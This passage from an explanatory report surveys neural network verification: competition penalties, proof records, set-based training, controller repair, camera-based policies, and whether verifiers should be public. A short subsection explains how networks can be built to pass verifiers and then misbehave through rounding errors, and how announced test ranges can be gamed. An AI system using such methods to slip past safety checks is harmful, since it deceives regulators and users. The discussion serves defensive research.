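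The penalty discourages some guessing, but not all. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool gains on average by guessing "verified" whenever it is more than 93.75 percent likely to be right. SobolBox, whose "verified" answers are not proofs, got full marks on two benchmarks in 2026. On a third, with image-generating networks, it answered 19 problems correctly but scored zero because of two penalties.

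Tools are penalized for rejected counterexamples as well as false proofs, so penalty counts do not measure how often a tool gives false proofs. Agate, a new verifier, received 955 penalties in 2026. Its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares them for submission.

### Matching the proof to the deployed network

For proofs about a deployed network, Szász and colleagues recommend strong assumptions about the system that runs it. If that system always adds in the same known order, a verifier can compute correct bounds by using the same order and precision and rounding outward. The proof then applies only to that system. A new processor or a library update could change the order of addition, which would require repeating the verification. The system may also have to give up some parallel computation, which makes the network slower. Szász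 and colleagues do not provide such a verifier.

Fixed-point arithmetic is an alternative to floating-point. It stores every number with the same number of digits after the point, so additions are exact and their order doesn't matter, as long as the total stays within range. Multiplications still round, but by a bounded amount. The network has to be converted to this format first, which slightly changes its behaviour.

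Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests seven general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such problems, with a limit of 15 minutes per run. Of the 6,384 runs, 757 gave a correct verdict, 213 gave a wrong one, and the rest were inconclusive, so 22 percent of the verdicts were wrong. Ten of the wrong verdicts were false claims of safety, all from one tool, and the others were false alarms. Verifying the code is the right goal, but these tools are not yet dependable enough to replace network verifiers.

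### Checking bounds against sample runs

A verifier's bounds should contain every value that the network computes. ACT tests this by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the results with the verifier's bounds. In the small example loop, a single run from x = 1 would expose the faulty range of [-0.4, 0.4], because the next state is 0.5.

Such tests take little effort, and developers can add them to almost any tool that computes bounds. A value clearly outside the bounds reveals a bug even if the property is true. But the test can miss a bound that is wrong only for rare inputs, and it cannot detect mistakes elsewhere in the program, such as a search that skips a branch.

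After a test exposes a bug, developers still have to find its cause. Zhou and colleagues mention DelBugV, a tool that shrinks a network while keeping the error, so developers have less to examine.

### Proof records

A proof record lets users check a "verified" verdict without trusting the verifier. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes Marabou's record as a tree with the same splits as the search, in which every branch ends in a contradiction that a simple program can confirm.

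Take the query from the section on Marabou, which asks whether the next state s of the small example loop can be 0.6 or more. With f₁ and f₂ as the outputs of the two ReLUs,

s = x - 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂.

In the branch where the first ReLU is active, f₁ - x = 0. The record tells the checker to multiply this equation by 0.5 and add it to the right-hand side, which gives

s = 0.5x + 0.5f₂.

In this branch, x is at most 1 and f₂ is at most 0, so s is at most 0.5, which contradicts s ≥ 0.6. In the other branch, f₁ = 0 and f₂ + x = 0. Subtracting half of the second equation gives s = 0.5x - 0.5f₁, which is at most 0 because x is not positive.

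The verifier has to find the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. The checker also confirms that each split covers both phases of a ReLU, and that limits such as f₂ ≤ 0 follow from earlier ones. Marabou stores a separate proof for each of these derived limits, called a lemma.

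The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier does not matter. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check one contradiction grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

The main obstacle is the size of the records. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and every branch needs its own contradiction. Reluplex needed 52,080 splits on the third ACAS Xu property, so records in this format would have contained about as many contradictions.

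Lemmas add to the proof's size because Marabou stores each one before it is clear whether the proof needs it. A program by Isac and colleagues removes the unnecessary ones. When a branch ends in a contradiction, the program finds the lemmas used to derive the contradiction, then the lemmas those depend on, and so on, and deletes the rest. In the first branch above, f₁ cancels out, so a lemma giving an upper limit for f₁ would be unnecessary. The program also checks whether the proof still works without some of the remaining lemmas.

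The best version of this method shrank the proof records by an average of 37 to 82 percent, depending on the benchmark. Checking time fell by 30 to 88 percent, but verification took 7 to 20 percent longer. These figures compare it with an earlier version of Marabou that also wrote proof records, so they leave out the overhead of producing records at all.

Proof records cover the network computed in exact arithmetic, so they do not rule out errors caused by rounding in the deployed network. Their format also depends on how the verifier works, so Marabou's records cannot be used to check α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT's developers have published their own work on generating and checking proofs, and the competition's organizers eventually want to require a proof for every "verified" answer.

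*TorchLean* (2026) describes a system for methods like α,β-CROWN's in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. One use is to have Lean check certificates for a network's bounds. The developers are still working on a Lean version of α,β-CROWN's complete method, including slope tuning and branch-and-bound search.

Developers could also prove that the verifier itself is correct, so that it would not need to write a record for every run. Isac and colleagues consider this infeasible for most complete verifiers because they are too complex. It may be realistic for individual components. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) uses Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier, to prove that one component of the verifier VeRAPAk always finishes and works correctly. A mistake in any other component could still lead to a false "verified".

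## Which properties can be checked in practice

The table compares five kinds of property. For the cruise-control car, these are whether the network always brakes when the gap is small, whether the gap stays safe for the next five seconds, which states the car can start from and still settle at its set speed, whether the gap stays safe forever, and how likely an unsafe gap is when the lead car brakes at random. The sizes in the table come from solved problems and are not hard limits.

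| Property | Tools | What the user supplies | Size of solved problems | Usual cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output rule for the network alone | Marabou, α,β-CROWN | network, input ranges, forbidden outputs | 300 ReLUs (ACAS Xu), some image networks | too many undecided ReLUs for the time limit |
| Safety or goal-reaching within a fixed time | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, immrax, NNV | network, plant equations, control period, starting set, unsafe or goal set | 12 state variables, 50 control steps | the computed sets grow too wide |
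| Stability region | α,β-CROWN, dReal | network, plant equations, Lyapunov function | 6 state variables | unsuitable Lyapunov function, or too many pieces to check |
| Invariant safe set | α,β-CROWN and other network verifiers | network, plant equations, barrier function or similar certificate | 6 state variables | unsuitable certificate, or too many pieces to check |
| Probability in a finite model | COOL-MC with Storm | network, list of states and transition probabilities | 1 million states on a laptop | the model does not fit in memory |

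Input-output rules require the least from the user but give the weakest guarantee, since a network can satisfy them and still steer an aircraft into a near collision. Stability regions and invariant safe sets cover all future time, but someone must first find a certificate that proves them. A user who has the plant's equations but no certificate would normally start with a reachability tool.

### What makes a problem hard

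Verification usually takes longer when a system has more state variables. CROWN-Reach verified the single pendulum, which has two, in 0.6 seconds, but needed almost an hour for the quadrotor, which has twelve. Wide starting sets are harder than narrow ones, and JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower than the benchmark's. Every control step adds some over-approximation error, which is probably why CartPole, with 500 steps, is so difficult. Nonlinear specifications, such as the speed limit in spacecraft docking, are hard to check against the sets that the tools compute. Network size also affects difficulty, and the networks in the closed-loop benchmarks have had fewer than a thousand neurons.

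The complexity of the formulas can matter more than the number of state variables or steps. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, study controllers that plan several steps ahead and improve the plan by gradient descent before every action. The verifier has to account for each gradient step as well as the plant's dynamics. Over five seconds, a planar quadrotor and a cart with a pole each take 50 control steps, with five gradient steps per control step for the quadrotor and eight for the cart. The cart is the harder problem, even though it has four state variables and the quadrotor has six. The gradient for a single action has 75 terms for the quadrotor, while for the cart it is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator.

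### The navigation benchmark

Developers can also make a problem easier by training the policy differently. The 2026 competition for closed-loop tools included a benchmark designed to measure this effect. A robot starts at rest near the point (3, 3) and has to be within half a unit of (0, 0) in each direction after six seconds. A square obstacle with corners at (1, 1) and (2, 2) blocks the straight path. Every 0.2 seconds, the policy takes in the robot's position, heading and speed and sets how fast it turns and accelerates.

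The benchmark has two policies, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced one, and training on sets of states produced the other. Sasaki and colleagues give these times in seconds:

| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified, 412 | verified, 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach | verified, 135 | verified, 22 |
| JuliaReach | not verified | verified, 7.6 |
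| immrax, continuous control | no result | verified, 33 |

CORA could verify the ordinary policy only by repeatedly splitting the set of starting states. CROWN-Reach split the set into 640 pieces for the ordinary policy and 25 for the other policy.

CORA's developers also invented this kind of training, and their tool gained the most, running about 180 times faster. Other tools also benefited. CROWN-Reach became six times faster, and JuliaReach, which had previously failed, produced a proof in under eight seconds. These results come from only one pair of policies, so they don't show how large the effect usually is.

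### Training on sets of states

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, introduced the method for networks that classify inputs. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to control policies. Their starting point is a standard method that trains two networks together, the policy and a critic, which estimates the total future reward of an action. The simpler of their two versions works as follows:

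1. The program puts a box around the current state, reaching a distance ε in every direction.
2. It pushes the box through the policy as a zonotope, which gives a set containing every action the policy could choose for states in the box.
3. It applies the action at the center of this set in the simulator and stores the outcome.
4. From stored outcomes, it updates the critic and then changes the policy's weights to increase

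estimated reward of the central action - (η/ε) × ln(width of the action set).

The number η sets how much the width counts. Every point in the action set has its own gradient, whereas ordinary training computes one gradient for one action. These gradients move the center toward higher reward and the other points toward the center.

The second term rewards policies that react less strongly to small changes in the state. It also rewards networks that are easier to bound, even if they compute the same function. In the small example loop, the policy is u = -ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). For states within 0.1 of zero, each ReLU can be active or inactive, and a zonotope gives actions in [-0.15, 0.15] although the true range is [-0.1, 0.1]. The network u = 1 - ReLU(x + 1) gives the same actions as this policy for x in [-1, 1], but its only ReLU is always active there, so the zonotope gives the exact range.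 Set-based training would therefore favor the second network.

Wendl and colleagues compared their method, set-based training, with adversarial training, which looks for a single bad input near each state and trains the policy to withstand it. Adversarially trained policies resisted the attacks used in training, but CORA could guarantee no better worst-case reward for them than for ordinarily trained policies. Set-based training produced policies that CORA could verify for state errors up to nine times larger. On the navigation task, ten rounds of training took 4.4 seconds instead of 2.4, and 12.4 seconds in the fuller version of the method, which also passes sets through the critic.

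Set-based training can produce overcautious policies. A simulated drone that only moves up and down reached its target height later with set-based training than with ordinary training. Set-based training also proves nothing by itself, so the finished policy still has to be checked with a verifier.

### Training on counterexamples

For stability, developers often train the policy together with its Lyapunov function V. *PolarNet* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a learner and a falsifier that take turns:

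1. The falsifier looks for states at which V fails to decrease.
2. The program adds these counterexamples to the training data.
3. The learner adjusts the policy and V until V decreases at the stored states.
4. The process repeats until the falsifier finds nothing new.

The falsifier may be an SMT solver such as dReal, which can also prove that no counterexample exists, or a gradient search, which is faster but cannot prove this. In *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), the first stage of training ends once fewer than 1 percent of the tested points violate the condition and no new counterexamples have been added for 100 rounds. A verifier would still return "falsified" at that point, although it is a sensible time to stop training.

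The loop also needs a good first policy, because with a poor one, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an earlier stage based on a theorem by Zubov. The theorem concerns a function W that is 0 at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region of attraction, and approaches 1 at the region's edge. If W also satisfies a certain equation for its rate of change, the region where W is below 1 is exactly the region of attraction, whereas an ordinary Lyapunov function may certify only part of it.

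Take a loop whose state changes at the speed -x + x³. Every start strictly between -1 and 1 converges to zero, and starts beyond those points run away. The function W(x) = x² fits the theorem. Its rate of change is

2x(-x + x³) = -2x²(1 - W),

which is negative everywhere inside the region except at the target, and W reaches 1 exactly at the two edges.

In the first stage, the program trains a network to behave like W. It draws half of the training states from inside the current estimate of the region and half from places where the network's output is close to 1. Random sampling would rarely land inside the region, which fills less than 1 percent of the training box for a cart with a pole. The program also enlarges the box whenever a simulated run leaves it and still converges. Training on counterexamples then removes the remaining violations, and α,β-CROWN checks the result.

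The regions of attraction were 5 to 150,000 times larger in volume than those from earlier methods. On the systems the team could verify, α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. The team includes developers of α,β-CROWN, but these timings support the team's argument that SMT solvers handle such formulas poorly.

### Repairing a controller that fails

If a trained policy fails verification, developers can retrain it, but this may cause new failures elsewhere. Blocking the last action before a violation may be too late. For example, a car that is already going too fast cannot brake in time to avoid a crash. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that uses the failed analysis to decide what to change and when.

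ReachECO works on policies that divide the state space into finitely many cells and choose one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues use networks of small lookup tables, which developers can train by gradient descent and then run as a digital circuit. Because every state in a cell gets the same action, the verifier doesn't have to bound the network, much as in Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu. The repair then proceeds in steps:

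1. A reachability analysis follows boxes of states forward until one of them may become unsafe.
2. The program tries other actions for the box just before the violation.
3. If none of them works, it goes back one more control step and looks for an action there that keeps every following box safe for one step longer.
4. A solver picks one action per cell so that all the repairs found so far work together, while staying close to the original policy.
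5. The analysis resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Kresse and colleagues prove that a repaired controller is safe for the plant model whenever the method returns one. It may also return "unknown".

In the version of cruise control used to test ReachECO, the lead car drives at constant speed and the controlled car must not hit it. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers, and the proofs cover all future time. When ReachECO was given the states from which a crash is unavoidable, verification and repair took 2 seconds and changed 8 percent of the cells. Retraining with the same information took 25 seconds and changed 97 percent. Given only the crash states, ReachECO took 19 seconds and changed 13 percent, while a retraining method produced no controller that avoided every crash in simulation.

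The team also certified three controllers for spacecraft docking. The proofs cover a larger starting region than the competition's and extend until the spacecraft has docked, which takes more than 850 control steps. The work took 15 to 65 minutes per controller. One controller needed no changes, and another needed changes in five cells. The third broke the rules in about a quarter of its simulated runs before the changes, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, fewer than one in 100,000. These results do not solve the competition's problem, because the competition's policy is an ordinary network and remains unverified.

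In a third test, a car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained a proof. The simulated runs almost never reached some of the changed cells. Those cells may have contained rare failures, or the computed sets may have been too wide there. A developer who needs a proof would accept the repair in either case.

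The method has so far worked only on systems with few state variables, and the search takes a lot of computation when a repair has to reach many steps back. The method also requires a policy built from cells, so a team with an ordinary network would have to train a new policy.

### Policies that act on camera images

Most proofs assume that the policy receives the true state, or the state plus a small error. A policy that works from camera images is much harder to verify, partly because nobody can write down the set of possible images. A rule such as "if the aircraft is left of the centerline, steer right" should hold for every image the camera could take from there, in any light and weather. A verifier can check a box of small pixel changes around one image, but that box contains hardly any of the other images the camera could take.

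In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) avoid describing images by assuming that the vision system reports the true state plus an error within known limits. An imagined opponent chooses the worst error at every moment. In the small example loop, the policy would see x + e instead of x, and the next state would be 0.5x - 0.5e. If e is always between -1 and 1, the state stays within [-1, 1] whatever errors the opponent chooses.

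Hamilton-Jacobi reachability handles more complicated plants by working backward in time on a grid of states. Each grid point holds the smallest margin to failure that the opponent can force from that state in the time remaining. At the final moment, this margin is the state's distance from failure. At each earlier step, it is the smaller of the state's own distance and the lowest margin among the states the opponent could bring about next. States whose margin is positive at the start time are safe.

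The first test was an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second on a runway 20 metres wide. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images and chose limits that covered a given share of them. If the errors stay within limits that cover up to 99.68 percent of those measured, an aircraft that starts on the centerline provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With limits that cover 99.7 percent, the controller can fail, but Lin and colleagues found other steering gains that remain safe.

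Here too, coverage measures how often the error on a single image stays within the limits, not how often a whole run is safe. If the camera supplied ten images a second and the errors were independent, almost half of all 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the limits. One such error may do no harm, but the proof no longer applies to that run. Real images may also cause larger errors than simulated ones.

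The second test was a lunar rover whose position estimate gets worse while its headlights are off. Its policy is a neural network, so Lin and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to bound the possible actions at each of 100 million grid points, which took half an hour. The analysis then showed how long the rover could safely drive in the dark. Random simulation of another controller for the same rover, with 10,000 runs from every grid state, missed many of the unsafe states.

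The grid limits this approach to small plants. With 100 points per variable, the quadrotor's twelve variables would need 10²⁴ points.

### Plants without a trusted model

Reachability tools and Lyapunov checks need equations for the plant. For some plants, such as a robot hand pushing a loose object, nobody has accurate enough equations. Developers can learn a model from data instead. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) designs a controller this way for a levitated iron ball, a system with three state variables, and dReal confirms the Lyapunov conditions throughout a region of states.

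Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, use a neural network as the plant model. They train it both to predict well and to give small reachable sets, and a planner recomputes these sets each time it chooses new actions. To keep this fast, they describe each set with linear or nearly linear polynomials, whose size grows only with the square of the number of variables. They tested the method in up to 72 dimensions, on quadrotors and on pushing a T-shaped block, including with a real robot. Seventy-two is far more than the twelve state variables in the competition, though the planner only has to plan a short way ahead.

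The computed sets contain every state that the learned model can reach, but not necessarily every position of the real block, which may slide in a way the network did not predict. Wendl and colleagues point to methods that choose a model whose reachable sets contain all recorded measurements. This is a good test of a model, but the next measurement could still fall outside those sets.

### Large robot models

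Large robot models combine several of these difficulties. Manganaris and colleagues describe a trend toward general-purpose models for robots, such as household assistants, that work alongside people in unstructured surroundings with open-ended goals. Such a model acts on images, in surroundings that nobody has equations for, and may have billions of parameters. Closed-loop tools already fail on much simpler robots. Wendl and colleagues trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but no existing tool could verify it because none supports Hopper's complex dynamics. They could only attack the policy and observe that it held up better than others.

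Writing the specification can be surprisingly easy. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied. In temporal logic, a formal language for behaviour over time, this takes one short line:

□ (C_busy ⇒ ¬C)

The square means "always", and C means the robot is in the conference room. In the formula, "busy" is either true or false. A real robot has to judge from its sensors whether anyone is in the room, and a proof would have to cover that judgment too.

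### The dispute over specifying the world

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that the proof is the easier part of formal verification. He has maintained the Python testing library Hypothesis and supports formal methods as one approach among several, but he disputes the claim that they could make advanced AI safe. One proposal for doing so combines a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI system safe with respect to both. He objects that this leaves the original problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong.

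His most extreme example is a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that each sequence is harmless to humans. Biologists do not know what much of human RNA does, so nobody could write the specification. He also considers networks with billions of parameters far too large to verify and dismisses proofs that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers.

The objection about size does not apply to a policy with 300 ReLUs, and rounding rarely matters for a small, trusted policy with a clear margin. The objection about the world model is stronger, and the people who build these tools partly accept it. Wendl and colleagues write that they generally cannot prove safety if the model differs from the real system.

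The case for narrow proofs is that they find and remove failures that testing misses, such as the infinite loops that Marabou found in a robot's navigation policy and the near collisions that Bak and Tran found. Both findings are counterexamples, which depend much less on the model than proofs do, because engineers can replay them on a better simulator or on the machine itself. Engineers can't check a proof this way. When ReachECO certifies a docking controller, the failures are gone from the model, but whether they are gone from the spacecraft depends on how well the equations describe it.

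People therefore disagree largely because they have different systems in mind. Four variables and well-tested physics describe most of what matters for a spacecraft near its target, and engineers can add a disturbance to cover much of the rest. No comparable list of variables exists for a household robot, and Hatfield-Dodds is right that a faster verifier would not supply one.

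## Should verification tools be released publicly?

Even a narrow proof is more useful when other people can run the verifier and check its answer, which depends on what the developers release. Most network verifiers are public, but many require commercial software, and one of the three best tools of 2026 is closed-source.

### What users can get today

A tool's licence determines who may read, change and pass on its code. Many tools also call separately licensed software, most often MATLAB or Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer problems. Academics can use Gurobi for free, according to the installation guide for DNNV, a program that runs several verifiers through one interface.

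The table shows how the tools did on the 3,373 problems in the regular track of the 2026 competition and which licences users need, according to Ladner and colleagues.

| Place | Tool | Proved | Refuted | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | Gurobi, for some benchmarks |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | none or Gurobi (entries conflict) |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | closed-source licence from its developer |
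| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | Gurobi |
| 5 | NNV | 1,028 | 963 | MATLAB |
| 6 | CORA | 878 | 898 | MATLAB |
| 7 | Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | none or Gurobi (entries conflict) |
| 8 | n2v | 632 | 1,045 | none |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | none |
| 10 | ACT | 799 | 759 | Gurobi, optional |
| 11 | nnenum | 683 | 695 | Gurobi, optional |
| 12 | SobolBox | 204 | 355 | none |
| 13 | Agate | 254 | 0 | none |

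The competition's summary lists no outside licence for Vibecheck or Bright, but both teams' own descriptions list Gurobi. Vibecheck's methods include mixed-integer programming, so a company using it will probably need a solver licence for some problems. n2v is the highest-placed tool that clearly needs no outside licence.

According to Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA*, the library that computes α,β-CROWN's bounds has a BSD 3-Clause licence. Anyone may use, change and sell such code if they keep the copyright notice and don't use the developers' names for advertising. NNV's developers call it open source, but Ecosyste.ms records no licence for it. This may be just a gap in the index, but a company should check the licence before building a product on the code.

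CEA-List, a French public research institute, keeps the code of its verification tool PyRAT closed but gives academics a free licence for research. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes the tool's methods. According to CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition*, Technip Energies used PyRAT on a network that detects anomalies on offshore drilling platforms, Renault on one that inspects welds, and Airbus on one that keeps drones from colliding. CEA-List also has a platform for specifying and verifying AI systems, CAISAR, which its *AI robustness and safety characterization software* presents, however, as open source.

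n2v is a Python successor to NNV from the same group at Vanderbilt University. It replaces MATLAB with PyTorch and solves its linear problems with HiGHS, a free solver. Tumlin and colleagues say that a Python version should broaden adoption. For now, users who switch give up some proving power, because n2v refuted more problems than NNV in 2026 but proved 39 percent fewer.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. The tool combines other groups' published methods, including zonotopes, star sets and bounding lines with adjustable slopes. They think its GPU branch-and-bound search may be new. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties for wrong answers. A beginner might not match this result in two months, since Bak had already developed the verifier nnenum and helps to organize the competition.

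In 2026 the organizers also published their evaluation platform, the software that runs each tool on each benchmark. Teams can install it on their own servers, where a Docker container imitates the rented Amazon machines, and find crashes before submitting. Renting machines for this testing had become expensive. The time limits for the 2026 problems add up to 147.5 hours per tool. The organizers acknowledge that the platform helps only teams with a suitable server.

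### False proofs and repeatable results

Developers and testers of these tools have argued that public code makes verification more trustworthy, partly because other people can find false proofs. Zhou and colleagues traced false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to auto_LiRPA, whose developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is unknown, but the suspected cause is its connection to Gurobi, whose code is closed. This contrast fits the argument for open code, but it is only one comparison, and Marabou's developers may have had little reason to investigate a version they had already replaced.

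Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) are a better example of outsiders than Zhou and colleagues, some of whom also develop α,β-CROWN. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, they built test problems whose correct answers were known by construction, ran widely used verifiers on them, and found several issues with numerical tolerances and one programming mistake. None of the five belonged to a team in the 2026 competition.

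These tests require permission to run the tool, but not its source code. Zhou and colleagues tested PyRAT, which is closed-source, the same way as the open tools and found no false proofs. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT received no penalties, while NeuralSAT, whose code is public, received 94. Outsiders can therefore gather evidence that a closed tool is reliable. Source code becomes important when a test fails, because someone has to find the mistake and work out which other tools share it.

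Releasing code also lets other people repeat published results. Sasaki and colleagues say they released the code behind the closed-loop results to make those results more trustworthy. For the network competition, Ladner and colleagues identify the exact version of each tool and publish the result files and scoring scripts. Tumlin and colleagues archived the models, specifications and scripts for NNV3 and kept the tests small enough to repeat in full within several hours, although doing so requires MATLAB.

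Rerunning a tool reproduces its bugs along with its correct answers, so it mainly protects against misreported results and forgotten settings. Comparing different tools on the same problem reveals more. Tumlin and colleagues compared NNV with MathWorks' own verification library for MATLAB on 40 ACAS Xu problems. NNV proved 19 of the properties with its approximate method, and the commercial library proved none. The library's only documented method for this type of property used interval arithmetic, whose bounds were too loose. Customers who had only the commercial product could easily have concluded that such properties were too hard to prove.

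MathWorks has since given its customers access to a stronger public tool, α,β-CROWN, through an interface added in MATLAB R2026a. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* describes the interface. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems.

### Access and public money

Public tools let a regulator repeat a manufacturer's analysis instead of relying on its report. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has shown interest in formal methods, and in 2023 it published a joint report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on using them to assure learned systems. One benchmark in the yearly competition contains networks that predict the remaining useful life of aircraft equipment. n2v solved all of the benchmark's 62 problems, as did PyRAT, α,β-CROWN and four other tools. For networks like these, a regulator could check a manufacturer's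 claims without buying a solver or asking CEA-List for a licence.

Small developers benefit in a similar way. SuperSimple needs no outside licence, and it solved 46 percent of the problems in the regular track on an ordinary processor. Kaulen wrote it partly to find out what people without specialist knowledge or large computers can achieve.

Verification tools can be hard to use even when their code is public. The MathWorks example sets 17 options before it checks a single ACAS Xu property with α,β-CROWN. It also rescales the network's first and last layers and the input limits, because the recommended options are designed for a different scaling from the one in MATLAB's copy of the networks. A small company that downloads the verifier still needs someone who understands these steps, since a mistake in the rescaling could lead to a correct proof of the wrong property.

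Another argument for release is that the public has already paid for much of this software. Ladner and colleagues received support for their work from the US National Science Foundation, the German Research Foundation, the US Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency. The National Science Foundation, DARPA and the US Department of Energy funded NNV3. Advocates of open science have long held that taxpayers should not have to pay again for the results of research they funded.

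The argument that publicly funded tools should be released comes from general science policy and does not settle the question for verifiers. CEA-List, for example, is a public institute, and a government may reasonably want its laboratories to earn some of their own money. Military funders may also have aims other than wide public use. Public funding still makes release a sensible default, and a developer who wants to keep a tool closed should have a specific reason.

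### What attackers would gain

The main arguments against release come from debates about software vulnerabilities and dual-use research, meaning research that can help both protect and harm people. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) points out that AI researchers had borrowed their views on publication from computer security, where publishing a vulnerability often helps defenders more than attackers because the developer can write a patch and send it to every user. The paper argues that the same cannot be assumed for AI research. Which side benefits more depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders have a workable fix.

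The later paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) focuses more narrowly on marginal risk. It argues that people should judge a release by the harm it makes possible beyond what existing technology allows. Neither paper is about verifiers, but the questions in both also apply to releasing verifiers.

A program that finds safety violations could help someone who wants to cause one. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses reachability analysis to find dangerous flaws in ordinary control software more quickly. The paper presents this method as a defence, but an attacker could use it to find the same flaws.

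The competition results give a rough idea of the marginal risk for networks. SuperSimple looks for counterexamples with a plain gradient search, a method attackers have had for years. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 27 percent as many properties. An advanced verifier therefore mainly adds the ability to show that no counterexample exists, which is more useful to a defender than to an attacker.

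The remaining 15 percent could still matter, because simple tests miss these counterexamples and a defender may not know about them. Bak and Tran's backward search found a near collision that random simulation would probably have missed. But to run such an analysis, an attacker needs the policy network and a good model of the plant. The manufacturer has both first and can run the same public tool before the system enters service. Keeping the network's weights private would hinder an attacker more than keeping the verifier private.

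Public tools are a greater risk for systems already in use that nobody has verified. Their operators may be unable to retrain a policy quickly, and may need approval for the new policy before they can install it on every machine. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, publishing a counterexample for such a system could favour attackers for months. Publishing only the verifier is less dangerous, because an attacker still has to obtain the network, model the plant and run the analysis.

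Withholding a verifier would also give little protection if other people could soon build their own. Two people using an AI coding tool brought Vibecheck close to the best existing verifier in two months. This only partly supports release, because they relied on published methods and public benchmarks. Rebuilding a verifier would take longer if the whole field had kept its work secret from the start, but methods that are already public can no longer be withheld.

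### Getting a bad network past a verifier

Knowing how a verifier works can help someone design a network that passes it and then misbehaves. Szász and colleagues built such networks, and all eight verifiers they tested missed some of them.

A sound verifier's "verified" verdict is true no matter how much the network's designer knows about the tool. A spam filter, by contrast, benefits from secrecy because spammers who know which clues it uses can avoid them. A designer can get a false verdict from a verifier only through a bug or a false assumption, such as the assumption that the deployed network doesn't round. Rounding errors occur in floating-point arithmetic generally, so hiding one tool's code would do little to stop designers from exploiting them and would make it harder for honest researchers to find bugs.

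Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The analogy supports releasing verifiers publicly, but it also suggests that some things, like the key, may be worth keeping secret. Suppose a regulator announced that it would test a cruise-control policy only for starting speeds between 30 and 30.2. A manufacturer could train the policy to behave well there and neglect all other speeds. The regulator could prevent this by requiring a proof for the full range of speeds or, where that is too hard, by not announcing which ranges it will check.

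### Military use

A verifier that helps a delivery drone stay on course can do the same for a military drone. If better assurance makes armed forces more willing to rely on learned controllers, public tools could speed up the use of autonomous weapons, including by governments that could not have developed the tools themselves. This concern comes from the wider debate about dual-use technology. DARPA and the US Air Force have funded verification work, which shows that the military is interested in it.

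Withholding the tools would probably affect civilian users more than large militaries, which can pay for their own. A proof about a weapon's behavior could prevent accidents, for example by showing that a drone never leaves a permitted area, but it could equally encourage a government to deploy a weapon it would otherwise have considered too unpredictable. The tools currently contribute little to either outcome. The largest plant in the 2026 closed-loop competition had 12 state variables, and verifying an actual weapon would also require a trustworthy model of its sensors and surroundings, which a verifier does not provide. The concern about deployment would be stronger if verification became the main obstacle to deploying such weapons.

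### Misleading labels

Verification can create misplaced trust, because the plant model may be wrong, as Hatfield-Dodds warns, and so may the tool. A free, easy-to-use verifier could also lead more companies to advertise a product as "verified" without explaining which property they proved.

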